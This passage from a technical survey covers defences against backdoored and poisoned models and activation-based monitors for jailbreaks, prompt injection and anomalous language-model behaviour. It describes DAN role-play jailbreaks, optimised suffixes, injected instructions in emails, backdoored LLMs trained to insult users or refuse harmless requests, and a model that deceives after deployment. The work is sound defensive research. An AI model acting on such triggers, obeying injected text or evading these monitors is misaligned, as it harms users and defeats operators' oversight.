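Real classes vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the deer have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction, perhaps because some stand in snow and others in forest. The variance in that direction is 9, more than the 4 in the direction of the trucks. The direction of greatest variance then reflects the background, so the defender removes deer in unusual surroundings and leaves the trucks in.

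In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found this problem in most of the attacks they tested. They fix it by whitening the activations so that the clean data have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the variance of 9 shrinks to 1, the direction of the trucks keeps its variance of 4, and the poison stands out again.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class would reduce every variance to 1, including the extra variance that reveals the trucks. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which recovers the mean and covariance of the clean majority even if a small share of the data is poisoned. The number of examples the estimator needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. A class with 5,000 images is far too small for 4,096 activations, so SPECTRE first keeps only the k directions with the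 most variance. No single k worked in every test, so SPECTRE tries many values and picks one automatically.

The final step is a new score, the quantum entropy score, which weights each direction according to its variance after whitening. It is a compromise between using only the main direction, which misses poison spread over several directions, and using the total squared length, which dilutes a signal confined to one. With Hayase and colleagues' setting, the main direction gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with a variance of 1. In their test with 500 poisoned images, the main direction alone left 118 in the data, squared length left 3, and the quantum entropy score left none. With 62 poisoned images hidden more carefully, squared length left 22 and the other two scores left 5 each.

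The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after each defence and retraining. The network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images in the target class.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Two-way clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

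With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures and clustering made the backdoor stronger, because they removed mostly clean images and so increased the proportion of poisoned ones. SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125, and this depended on robust estimation. It removed only 51 when Hayase and colleagues whitened with the ordinary covariance, and none when they skipped whitening. In nine tests where the poisoned images had labels that look correct to a person, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image, while spectral signatures removed none in four of the tests.

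The older methods do worse here than in the papers that introduced them. Tran and colleagues removed nearly all 250 poisoned images in most of their tests, including some where the backdoor was no stronger than the one in the table. Part of the gap may come from the table's use of a single trigger, with trucks as the source and deer as the target. The clustering baseline also applied k-means directly to the activations, without first reducing them to independent components.

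SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how many examples are poisoned. It picks the class with the highest average quantum entropy score as the target class. This identified the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. But some class always has the highest score, so SPECTRE would also pick a target in a dataset with no poisoned examples.

### Testing whether a class is one group or two

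SCAn, the method of Tang and colleagues, addresses this by testing whether each class is poisoned. It treats an activation as the sum of two parts:

f(x) = identity of the class + variation

In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose and expression. The key assumption is that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. Different people smile in much the same way, for example, and different traffic signs appear in similar ranges of light. The defender can then estimate the variation from a small set of trusted images covering all classes. The approach resembles the Mahalanobis detector, which also shares one covariance matrix across all classes.

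For each class in the suspect data, SCAn compares two explanations. One is a single group around the mean μ, and the other is two groups around the means μ₁ and μ₂, all with the same covariance S. The program starts by assigning examples to the two groups at random, then alternates between estimating the means and reassigning the examples until the groups stop changing. If d is the Mahalanobis distance measured with S, the test statistic is

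J = sum over the class of [d(x, μ)² − d(x, mean of x's own group)²]

Two means always fit at least as well as one, so J is large even for a clean class. SCAn therefore compares each class with the others:

J* = |J − median J| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

It flags a class if J* exceeds e², or about 7.4. In the running example with round clouds, a clean class of 5,000 deer has a J of about 3,200, and adding the 500 trucks raises it to about 16,400. If the values for the clean classes typically lie within 100 of the median, J* for the poisoned class is about 89. The comparison works as long as fewer than half of the classes are poisoned.

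Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 poisoned networks for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and 320 for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 trusted images. On ordinary attacks, SCAn and activation clustering both detected 99.5% of the poisoned classes without a false alarm, although activation clustering requires no trusted images. SCAn's extra assumptions therefore bring no measurable benefit against ordinary attacks, so any advantage must come from harder ones. Activation clustering's failures in Hayase and colleagues' tests were on a harder task, which was to remove every poisoned image rather than only find the poisoned class, and those tests included far fewer poisoned images.

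*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates poisoned examples from clean ones using each training example's influence on the network's parameters instead of its activations. Silhouette scores, which measure how well clusters are separated, were 122% higher on average than with ordinary representations.

### Judging a finished model

A developer who downloads a model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) assume that the defender has no data, clean or poisoned. Their method measures how strongly the representation of one class dominates that of another when the two are mixed.

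The defender cuts the network at a middle layer. The layers before the cut turn an input into a representation v, and the layers after the cut turn v into a label. Take a representation v_b that the network labels b and another, v_k, that it labels k. The relative competition score is the smallest share β of v_k that changes the label of the mixture to k:

mixture = (1 − β) · v_b + β · v_k

Suppose class b's score leads class k's by 6 points at v_b, k leads by 2 points at v_k, and the lead changes linearly between them. The label changes when 6(1 − β) = 2β, so β = 0.75. Class b dominates because the mixture must be three-quarters v_k before the label changes. If the two leads were equal, the label would change at β = 0.5.

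Zhang and colleagues first computed these scores with real images, using poisoned images to represent the target class. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, the average scores they highlight were 0.52 and 0.44. With a trigger that worked on every class, the target class averaged 0.65, because the activations of poisoned images outweighed the others. With a trigger that worked on only one class, that class averaged 0.32. With triggers tailored to each image, the target class averaged 0.17. A backdoor can therefore make a score unusually high or unusually low, so BARBIE has to check for both.

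A defender without poisoned images can't repeat this measurement directly. Zhang and colleagues instead search for representations that the later layers assign to each label. For every label they find one ordinary representation and another that raises the label's score while lowering the scores of all other labels, which makes any abnormal dominance easier to see. They compute competition scores from these artificial representations and summarise them with averages, differences and measures of the distribution's shape. They treat a model as suspect if these figures fall outside the range for clean models.

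The tests covered more than 10,000 models, four datasets and 14 kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues report that, compared with seven other methods, BARBIE raised the average detection rate by 17.05% for triggers that work on every class, 27.72% for triggers limited to one class, 43.17% for triggers tailored to each input, and 11.48% for attacks in which the poisoned examples have correct labels. BARBIE also had lower false positive rates than the other methods. These gains don't show how many backdoored models a developer would still miss.

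Many backdoor detectors look for a class whose statistics stand out. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. A clean class may stand out because it is easy to recognise, and a subtle backdoor may be weaker than the ordinary features of its target class. Comparing a model with clean models, as BARBIE does, may reduce the first problem if those models have similar classes.

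Even a correct verdict has limited use. It tells the developer not to deploy the model, but doesn't identify the poisoned inputs.

### Following one input through the layers

An operator who has to use a suspect model can screen its inputs instead. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this by tracking an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. A truck image with a trigger for the class "deer" may be close to other trucks in the early layers and close to deer by the last ones. An ordinary deer image should stay close to other deer through more of the layers.

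The operator needs a set of trusted images, 200 per class in the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB experiments, and saves their activations at every layer. When the model labels a new input "deer", the detector sorts the trusted images at each layer by their distance from the input and notes the rank of the closest deer. A rank of 1 means that the nearest image of all is a deer. Here are made-up ranks for a network with five layers:

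| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deer | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck with trigger | 40 | 35 | 28 | 6 | 1 |
| Weight of the layer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ordinary deer, weighted | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Truck with trigger, weighted | 0 | 8.75 | 14 | 5.4 | 1 |

The two inputs have the same rank at the last layer, so a detector that used only that layer's ranks could not distinguish them. But the changes in rank between successive layers add up to 4 for the deer and 39 for the truck.

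The weights reflect how clearly each layer separates the predicted class from the others. Mo and colleagues link each trusted image to its nearest neighbours and measure how many more links than expected by chance connect two images in the predicted class or two images outside it. They scale the weights from 0 for the layer with the least clear separation to 1 for the layer with the clearest. Clean inputs often have erratic ranks in layers where the classes overlap, so giving those layers low weights keeps them from causing false alarms.

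For each class, the operator then fits an outlier detector to the weighted ranks of clean images and sets the threshold so that the detector flags about 5% of these images. An earlier version of the method, TED, used unweighted ranks and one detector for all classes.

Mo and colleagues compared these methods on an ordinary attack. They also tested STRIP, which overlays an input on other images and checks whether the prediction is unusually stable. The table gives the precision they report and the recall calculated from their precision and F1 scores.

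| Detector | CIFAR-10, precision | CIFAR-10, recall | GTSRB, precision | GTSRB, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 95.3% | 99% | 91.6% | 83% |
| SCAn | 94.1% | 80% | 90.9% | 70% |
| TED | 94.8% | 91% | 95.1% | 99% |
| TED-LaST | 96.7% | 99% | 95.1% | 99% |

On ImageNet100, a set of larger images in 100 classes, TED-LaST had a precision of 93.0% and a recall of about 92%. Its refinements matter little against an ordinary attack, though. STRIP did about as well as TED-LaST on CIFAR-10, and TED matched its results exactly on GTSRB.

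SCAn did much better when Tang and colleagues tested it on single inputs, catching 99% of poisoned GTSRB images at a false positive rate of 0.55%. Their version updates its two groups as inputs arrive, and they estimate that it needs about 50 poisoned inputs before it detects further ones reliably. An attacker who uses the trigger only once would therefore escape detection, whereas TED-LaST can classify the first input it receives.

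Mo and colleagues mainly tested TED-LaST on equal numbers of poisoned and clean images. If only one input in a thousand contained a trigger, its precision would fall to about 2% at a 5% false positive rate. The 200 trusted images per class are too few to set a much stricter threshold reliably.

*TED++* (2025) points out that ranks can also mislead when many distances are nearly equal, because an input that lies off the surface formed by a class can still have members of that class as its nearest neighbours. To fix this, it models a thin tube around each class at every layer and ranks inputs by their position relative to the tube's boundary.

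## Flagging triggers and adversarial prompts as a language model runs

TED-LaST compares an input with trusted examples of the class the network predicts. A language model outputs text instead of a class, so a monitor needs another way to describe normal processing. Min and colleagues' Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) uses the changes that successive layers make to a prompt's representation. It requires 200 clean prompts and access to the model's activations, but no examples of attacks or trusted copy of the model.

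### From 32 changes to one score

LCF looks only at the last token of the prompt and subtracts each layer's list of activations from the next:

δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)

In Llama-3-8B, measuring the change in activations between layers gives 32 vectors with 4,096 entries each. Min and colleagues tried 16 signals on this model, including the length of the activations and the cosine similarity between layers. The change between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones.

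The operator computes the changes for the 200 clean prompts and finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every entry. A new prompt's distance at layer ℓ is

s(ℓ) = ‖(δ(ℓ) − μ(ℓ)) / σ(ℓ)‖

where each entry is divided by its own standard deviation. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between entries, since 200 prompts are too few to estimate them. It gives the most weight to entries that hardly vary among clean prompts, which is where Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of attack.

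Some layers produce larger distances than others. LCF therefore subtracts the average distance of clean prompts at that layer and divides by their standard deviation, which gives each layer a z-score. The final score combines all the layers:

D = √(zᵀ R⁻¹ z)

Here z is the list of z-scores and R is their covariance across the clean prompts. The four models in the experiments have only 28 to 48 layers, so 200 prompts are enough to estimate R with shrinkage.

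Take a model with three layers and two activations per layer. The last token's activations start at (1.0, 2.0) and move to (2.0, 2.5), then (4.0, 2.1), then (5.0, 4.1). Suppose that for clean prompts, the distance moved at each layer averages 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.65.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | (1.0, 0.5) | (2.0, −0.4) | (1.0, 2.0) |
| Mean for clean prompts | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.0, 1.0) |
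| Standard deviation for clean prompts | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.1) | (1.0, 1.0) |
| Standardised change | (0, 1) | (1, −4) | (1, 1) |
| Distance s | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| z-score | −0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |

If the z-scores of clean prompts have a correlation of 0.5 between every two layers, the formula becomes

D² = 2 · [sum of z² − ¼ · (sum of z)²] = 2 · (19.75 − 4.60) = 30.3

so D is 5.5. If 90% of clean prompts score below 2.5, LCF flags this prompt. The alarm comes from the smallest of the six changes, −0.4, because clean prompts vary by only 0.1 in that entry.

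Min and colleagues expect a disturbance spread over several correlated layers to stand out even if no single layer looks extreme. In this example, whether it stands out depends on the pattern of z-scores. A prompt with z-scores of 2, −2 and 0 scores 4.0, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores only 2.8, because clean prompts also tend to have high z-scores at several layers together. Negative z-scores count too, so LCF can flag a prompt for changes that are unusually close to the average.

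LCF refuses a prompt if D exceeds the 90th percentile of the clean prompts' leave-one-out scores. The average false positive rate exceeded the 10% target on all four models. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, but chance alone would probably have put some of the averages below 10%. Part of the excess may arise because a left-out prompt still contributes to the means and standard deviations within each layer, which makes it look slightly more normal than a new prompt.

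LCF uses activations that the model computes anyway, and it added less than 0.1% to the running time.

### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues fine-tuned each of the four models to contain one backdoor at a time. Each backdoor paired one of seven kinds of trigger, ranging from a single odd word to a style of writing, with one of two behaviours, insulting the user or refusing harmless requests. This makes 56 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts for which the attack succeeded.

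| Model | Without LCF | With LCF | With LCF, including the corrupted model | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | none corrupted | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | none corrupted | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.5% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The main figures exclude two "corrupted" models, one Llama-3 and one Qwen2.5-14B, which misbehaved even without the trigger. LCF missed about 77% of the attacks on each. Excluding them is defensible, because an operator who reads a few replies to ordinary prompts should notice the problem. But LCF's false positive rates were 11.5% and 14.5%, so an operator who didn't read the replies could not have spotted the problem from its alarm rate.

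The weakest remaining result was on Llama-3, where one backdoor that combined several triggers still worked 30% of the time. On Qwen2.5-14B, another still worked 10% of the time. One layer alone separated its prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.989, but combining all the layers diluted that signal.

Relying on one layer is riskier, however. Min and colleagues also tested a version that monitors only the third layer from the end. On Gemma-2, it did slightly better than LCF, with an attack success rate of 0.1%, because backdoors in that model mostly show up in late layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate was 14.2%, and one backdoor with a signal in the middle layers still worked 70% of the time.

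Another defence, fine-tuning the models on 100 clean examples, left average attack success rates of 19.3% on Llama-3 and more than 99% on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2. CleanGen, which checks the words of a reply against a clean model, left 1.3% on Llama-3, 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2. It did better than LCF only on Llama-3, and it needs twice the memory and a clean model the operator can trust.

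LCF's false positive rate is a serious obstacle to using it. In the earlier example of a million inputs a day, LCF would refuse about 150,000 legitimate prompts at a rate of 15%. A stricter threshold would help, but 200 clean prompts are too few to set one for a target rate much below 1%.

### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Min and colleagues then applied the same procedure to models without backdoors. The jailbreaks were "DAN" prompts (which tell the model to play an AI without rules), softer role-play prompts, and harmful requests with suffixes produced by an optimisation program. The table also includes the control mentioned earlier, harmful requests in plain words.

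| Share flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DAN" role-play | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Optimised suffixes | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests in plain words | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

LLMScan, which learns from labelled attacks, had a higher AUROC than LCF in almost every case. Its average advantage was 0.16 on Llama-3 but only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan also had an easier task, because Min and colleagues trained a separate version for each model and each kind of attack and tested each one on other prompts of that kind. It runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took 5 to 25 seconds.

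The prompt injection tests used an email assistant and an assistant that answers questions about code. Each of 100 emails and 100 code questions had a clean version and otherwise identical versions with an added instruction. LCF flagged every added instruction written as ordinary text, on all four models and in both settings, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%. When the added instruction contained malicious code, LCF flagged all the altered emails, where code looks out of place. Of the code questions altered this way, it flagged 43% on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one example on Llama-3, the question with injected code scored 3.65, lower than the clean version's 4.24.

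LCF might just respond to extra text. Min and colleagues tested whether longer additions raised the score more, and found that they raised it less in all eight combinations of model and setting. But additions appeared in every altered version and in no clean one, so LCF could still be responding to their presence. A better control would add harmless text of the same length, such as an email signature, to the clean versions. In the paper's printed examples, a conspicuous label also introduces the added instruction, so LCF may have detected the label. The label alone can't be enough, because LCF missed the code question that scored 3.65 on Llama-3, which had the label.

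For these tests, Min and colleagues calibrated LCF on clean emails or clean code questions. Calibration on general instructions did not transfer to either setting, so an operator has to collect clean prompts from each application and recalibrate when its use changes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures the effect of a calibration mismatch on another monitor, a probe on a model's middle layer. With a threshold set to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark.

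### Detectors that also use harmful examples

A monitor that uses only clean prompts can detect unusual inputs but can't tell which are harmful, so four other detectors also use harmful examples. Three of them need only harmful requests in plain words. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built the first, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), to find prompts that disturb a model's tendency to refuse. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* presents the second, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). The third, from *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), monitors the reply as the model writes it. The fourth, from *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), also uses labelled jailbreaks.

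| Detector | Signal | Examples needed | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | Unusual changes between layers | 200 clean prompts | Flagged 92% to 100% of DAN prompts |
| RTV | Similarity to a "refusal direction" at three layers and five tokens | 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts | Caught every prompt from five of nine attacks, but 58% from an attack called PAIR |
| MTK | Rank of the nearest harmless prompts at each layer | 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts | Average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2-7B |
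| TrajGuard | Drift of the reply towards harmful prompts | 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful prompts | Cut the average success of twelve attacks on Vicuna-7B from 75% to 5% |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Patterns in each layer's activations | Labelled harmless prompts and jailbreaks | Blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts working |

The results can't rank the detectors, because the models, attacks and measures all differ.

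RTV's refusal direction is the difference between a layer's average activations for harmless and harmful prompts. For a new prompt, the detector computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations of the last five tokens at three layers, which gives 15 numbers. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and takes the smaller:

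score = min(distance to harmless prompts, distance to harmful prompts)

Suppose one of the 15 similarities averages 0.2 for harmless prompts and −0.4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A jailbreak that weakens the refusal signal without removing it might have a similarity of −0.1, six standard deviations from either average. A plainly harmful request gets a low score because it fits the harmful group, so RTV does not flag it and relies on the model to refuse.

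PAIR prompts are hard for RTV to detect because a language model writes them to sound natural, and their activations resemble those of harmless prompts. Derya and Sunar compared RTV with JBShield, which learns from 30 examples of each kind of attack. JBShield caught 77% of the PAIR prompts. It also caught 97% of the prompts from another attack, AutoDAN, while RTV caught 72%. RTV, which needs no attack examples, did as well as JBShield or better on six of the nine attacks.

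MTK resembles TED-LaST, with harmless and harmful prompts in place of classes. At each layer, it sorts 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the 30 nearest are harmful and the next ten are harmless, the average is 35.5. An outlier detector fitted on harmless prompts then scores the sequence of averages across the layers. Jailbreaks tend to start near harmful references and move towards harmless ones in the deeper layers, which may be why the model complies. MTK's average AUROC over three attacks fell from 0.938 to 0.838 when it used 200 references of each kind instead of 800.

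A jailbreak can also look harmless until the model starts to answer it. Liu and colleagues therefore score each token of the reply at eight layers:

score = distance to harmless prompts − distance to harmful prompts

A token with distances of 12 and 30 scores −18, and one with distances of 25 and 10 scores 15. TrajGuard averages the scores over recent tokens and over the layers. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model (in the experiments, the monitored model itself) judges the prompt and the partial reply. TrajGuard stopped the reply after about 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but after about 86 for one. A user may already have read that much of the reply by the time it stops.

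Monitoring the reply helps with prompts written in cipher, because the model has to decode them to answer. Llama Guard 3, a guard model that read only the prompts, did not reduce the success rate of these attacks. TrajGuard reduced it from an average of 29% to 14% across four models.

Liu and colleagues also tested TrajGuard with parts removed. The full system raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts by 1.0 percentage point. Without the judge, the increase was 18.4 points. When they removed the activation scores and called the judge every 40 tokens instead, the increase was again 1.0 point, but the delay per reply grew from 190 to 750 milliseconds.

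Kadali and Papalexakis stack the activations of many prompts at one layer into a three-dimensional table of prompts, tokens and activations. They approximate the table as a sum of 20 simple patterns, which reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, and train a small classifier on these. They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety training, so that the model's own refusals could not inflate the result. The model skipped any layer where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 70%. A garbled reply to a jailbreak counted as a success. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, and neither set included many optimised attacks, so the 78% success rate may not hold for unfamiliar jailbreaks.

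### The depth at which threats appear

Min and colleagues found that different threats disturb different layers. Optimised suffixes and DAN prompts caused their largest deviations in the first six layers, where the model first processes unusual text, while plainly harmful requests caused theirs around layers 12 to 23. They place the disturbance from injected instructions mainly in the middle of the network, where those instructions conflict with the user's task, and the disturbance from backdoors in the later half, where the model forms its output.

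The evidence for this pattern is mixed. The best single layer for detection was in the last third of the network for 11 of 14 backdoors on Gemma-2, but for only 4 of 14 on Llama-3. Injected text caused its largest shift in the last third for four of the eight combinations of model and setting, including three of the four with code questions.

Detectors find jailbreaks at different depths. Kadali and Papalexakis could separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts in early layers across eight models, which agrees with LCF. MTK, however, worked better with the second half of the layers than with the first on both models used for that comparison. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) used trends in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and found the clearest signal about 69% of the way through the network on average. Jailbreaks were associated with a downward trend on Llama and Qwen3 models and an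 upward trend on Gemma.

These findings are compatible because each detector measures something different. An odd string of characters may disturb the early layers, while the meaning of a fluent request emerges only later. An operator therefore shouldn't infer the type of attack from the layer where it was detected. Kadali and Papalexakis point out that a layer can separate attacks from clean prompts without causing the bad behaviour.

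### Attack, harmful topic or odd wording

A jailbreak usually combines an attempt to get around the model's safety training, a harmful topic and unusual wording. A detector that responds to any of these will do well if the other test prompts are ordinary questions. Prompts that contain only some of these features can show which one matters:

| Test prompt | Attack | Harmful request | Alarming words | Unusual form |
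|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | yes | yes | often | often |
| Harmful request in plain words | no | yes | often | no |
| Harmless question with alarming words | no | no | yes | no |
| Harmless request in a role-play frame | no | no | no | yes |

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied controls of this kind to simple classifiers trained on the last layer's activations. The classifiers distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with at least 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate in most cases. The activation classifiers caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts in unfamiliar datasets.

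They then had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a question about how to make a bomb. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. After a second rewrite changed the phrasing but kept the content harmless, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

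Wang and colleagues conclude that such classifiers learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harm. That is a fair description of these classifiers, but the activations may still contain a better signal. Harmful content and a particular phrasing always occurred together in the training data, so a classifier could fit the data equally well using either one. LLMScan's AUROC of 0.98 or more on plainly harmful requests doesn't show that it detects harm rather than phrasing, because its training and test prompts came from the same set. A stronger test would include harmless prompts with the same phrasing in the training data, then evaluate the classifier on a new dataset.

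Similarly, a quarter of MTK's harmless references are questions with alarming words from the OR-Bench benchmark. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK flagged 2% of OR-Bench questions and caught 95% of the jailbreaks with optimised suffixes. Having OR-Bench questions among its references probably helped. But when MTK's developers gave seven other detectors the same kind of examples, false alarms on these questions fell and recall usually fell too, in one case from 73% to 41%. These results are the best evidence that a detector based on activations can avoid flagging harmless prompts just because they contain alarming words, although testing on questions from a different benchmark would make the evidence more convincing.

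TrajGuard's activation scores vary with a prompt's topic. TrajGuard called its judge 0.06 times per ordinary instruction but 0.47 times per XSTest question, although both sets were harmless.

On Llama-3, LCF seems to respond mainly to a prompt's form, since it flagged most DAN prompts but few of the plainly harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-14B it flagged most of those requests too, so the topic or its vocabulary must matter there. Content doesn't have to be harmful to be flagged, since the instructions that LCF caught in emails asked for harmless things, such as an answer in a simple cipher. None of these tests included harmless role-play requests, so the high detection rate for DAN prompts could mean that LCF would also flag someone writing a play.

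Comparing collections of harmless prompts can show whether a probe is detecting a prompt's source rather than its harmfulness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested an early-layer probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts in one benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.643. The same probe separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was better at distinguishing prompts by source than by harmfulness. An operator can check for this problem before deployment, without any attacks, by measuring the false positive rate on each kind of harmless prompt the service receives.

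Some failures also begin with an ordinary prompt. Min and colleagues tested whether LCF could predict which questions a model would answer wrongly in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models.

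## Catching language-model failures nobody anticipated

LCF probably failed on TruthfulQA because the questions were ordinary and only the answers were wrong. Other failures can also follow ordinary requests, such as when an assistant reports that a failed task succeeded or flatters a user who needed a warning. A classifier trained on known failures may not recognise a new kind. A detector fitted only to normal behaviour needs no examples of failures, so it could catch a new kind if the failure changes the model's activations.

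### The same output for a different reason

Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes a way to detect such failures. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the model produced it for different internal reasons than on trusted data. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted examples, the predicted pictures show a diamond because the diamond stays in the vault. On a new input, the pictures may look the same because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the cameras.

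OOD detection, by contrast, flags unfamiliar inputs. An input can be unfamiliar even when the mechanism isn't, as when a model adds two unusually long numbers by its usual method. A model can also handle a familiar kind of request in a way it never did on the trusted data.

Christiano expresses the goal with a number f(x) that measures some property of the output, such as how clearly the predicted pictures show a diamond. On trusted data, f varies around an average E[f], and an explanation of the model's workings should account for this variation. For a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference

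f(x*) − E[f]

the same explanation covers. If f(x*) is 5 above the average and the explanation accounts for only 1, something else produced the other 4.

Christiano hoped that this would expose a model that answers honestly during training and deceives people after deployment. But such a model arguably gives both kinds of answer for the same reason, which is that they serve its goals. A narrower definition of "reason" would separate the two cases, but it would also flag harmless new behavior, such as a new way of protecting the diamond.

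In 2022, the centre had no adequate definition of an explanation. *Returning to ARC* describes the search for explanations as the centre's core agenda, and *Low probability estimation* reports a move to theoretical work on simple networks with random weights. Experiments on language models therefore use rougher substitutes for explanations, mostly distances between activations.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

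In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested these substitutes on models that had learned two ways of answering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions on topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Each prompt contained a name. The models learned to answer correctly if the name was one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule if it was one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

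Johnston and colleagues fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice names. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob prompts among hard questions with the other twelve names from each group. Every test prompt had a new name and a harder question, so the detectors could not separate the groups by novelty alone.

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind both tests, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on it in *MAD research update*. A detector could do well on that version just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues added the other names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. So some of the earlier success came from recognising an unfamiliar input.

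They tried many kinds of features besides the activations. One was attribution, an estimate of how much the model's answer would change if an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) produced its average output instead. Others came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their anomaly scores included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tasks, averaged over detectors.

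| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, the detectors performed close to chance on populations and sentiment, even though the model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on those tasks. It never learned to do so on hemispheres and sentence pairs, which explains the low scores there. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The group then gave this work a lower priority.

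The Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The quantum entropy score, which SPECTRE uses to find poisoned images, reached 0.936 and 0.791. But it also used the unlabelled test prompts, so it suits an operator who collects traffic and searches it later, and can't stop the first anomalous answer.

One result supports the idea that a detector can pick up the reason behind an answer. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on Mistral the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on those questions (0.828) than on questions where the two groups' answers differ (0.790). Detection therefore didn't depend on the answer being wrong. But the model has to represent which group a name belongs to before it can choose how to answer, and the detector may have picked up only the group.

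Success depended mainly on how far apart the two groups lay in feature space. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

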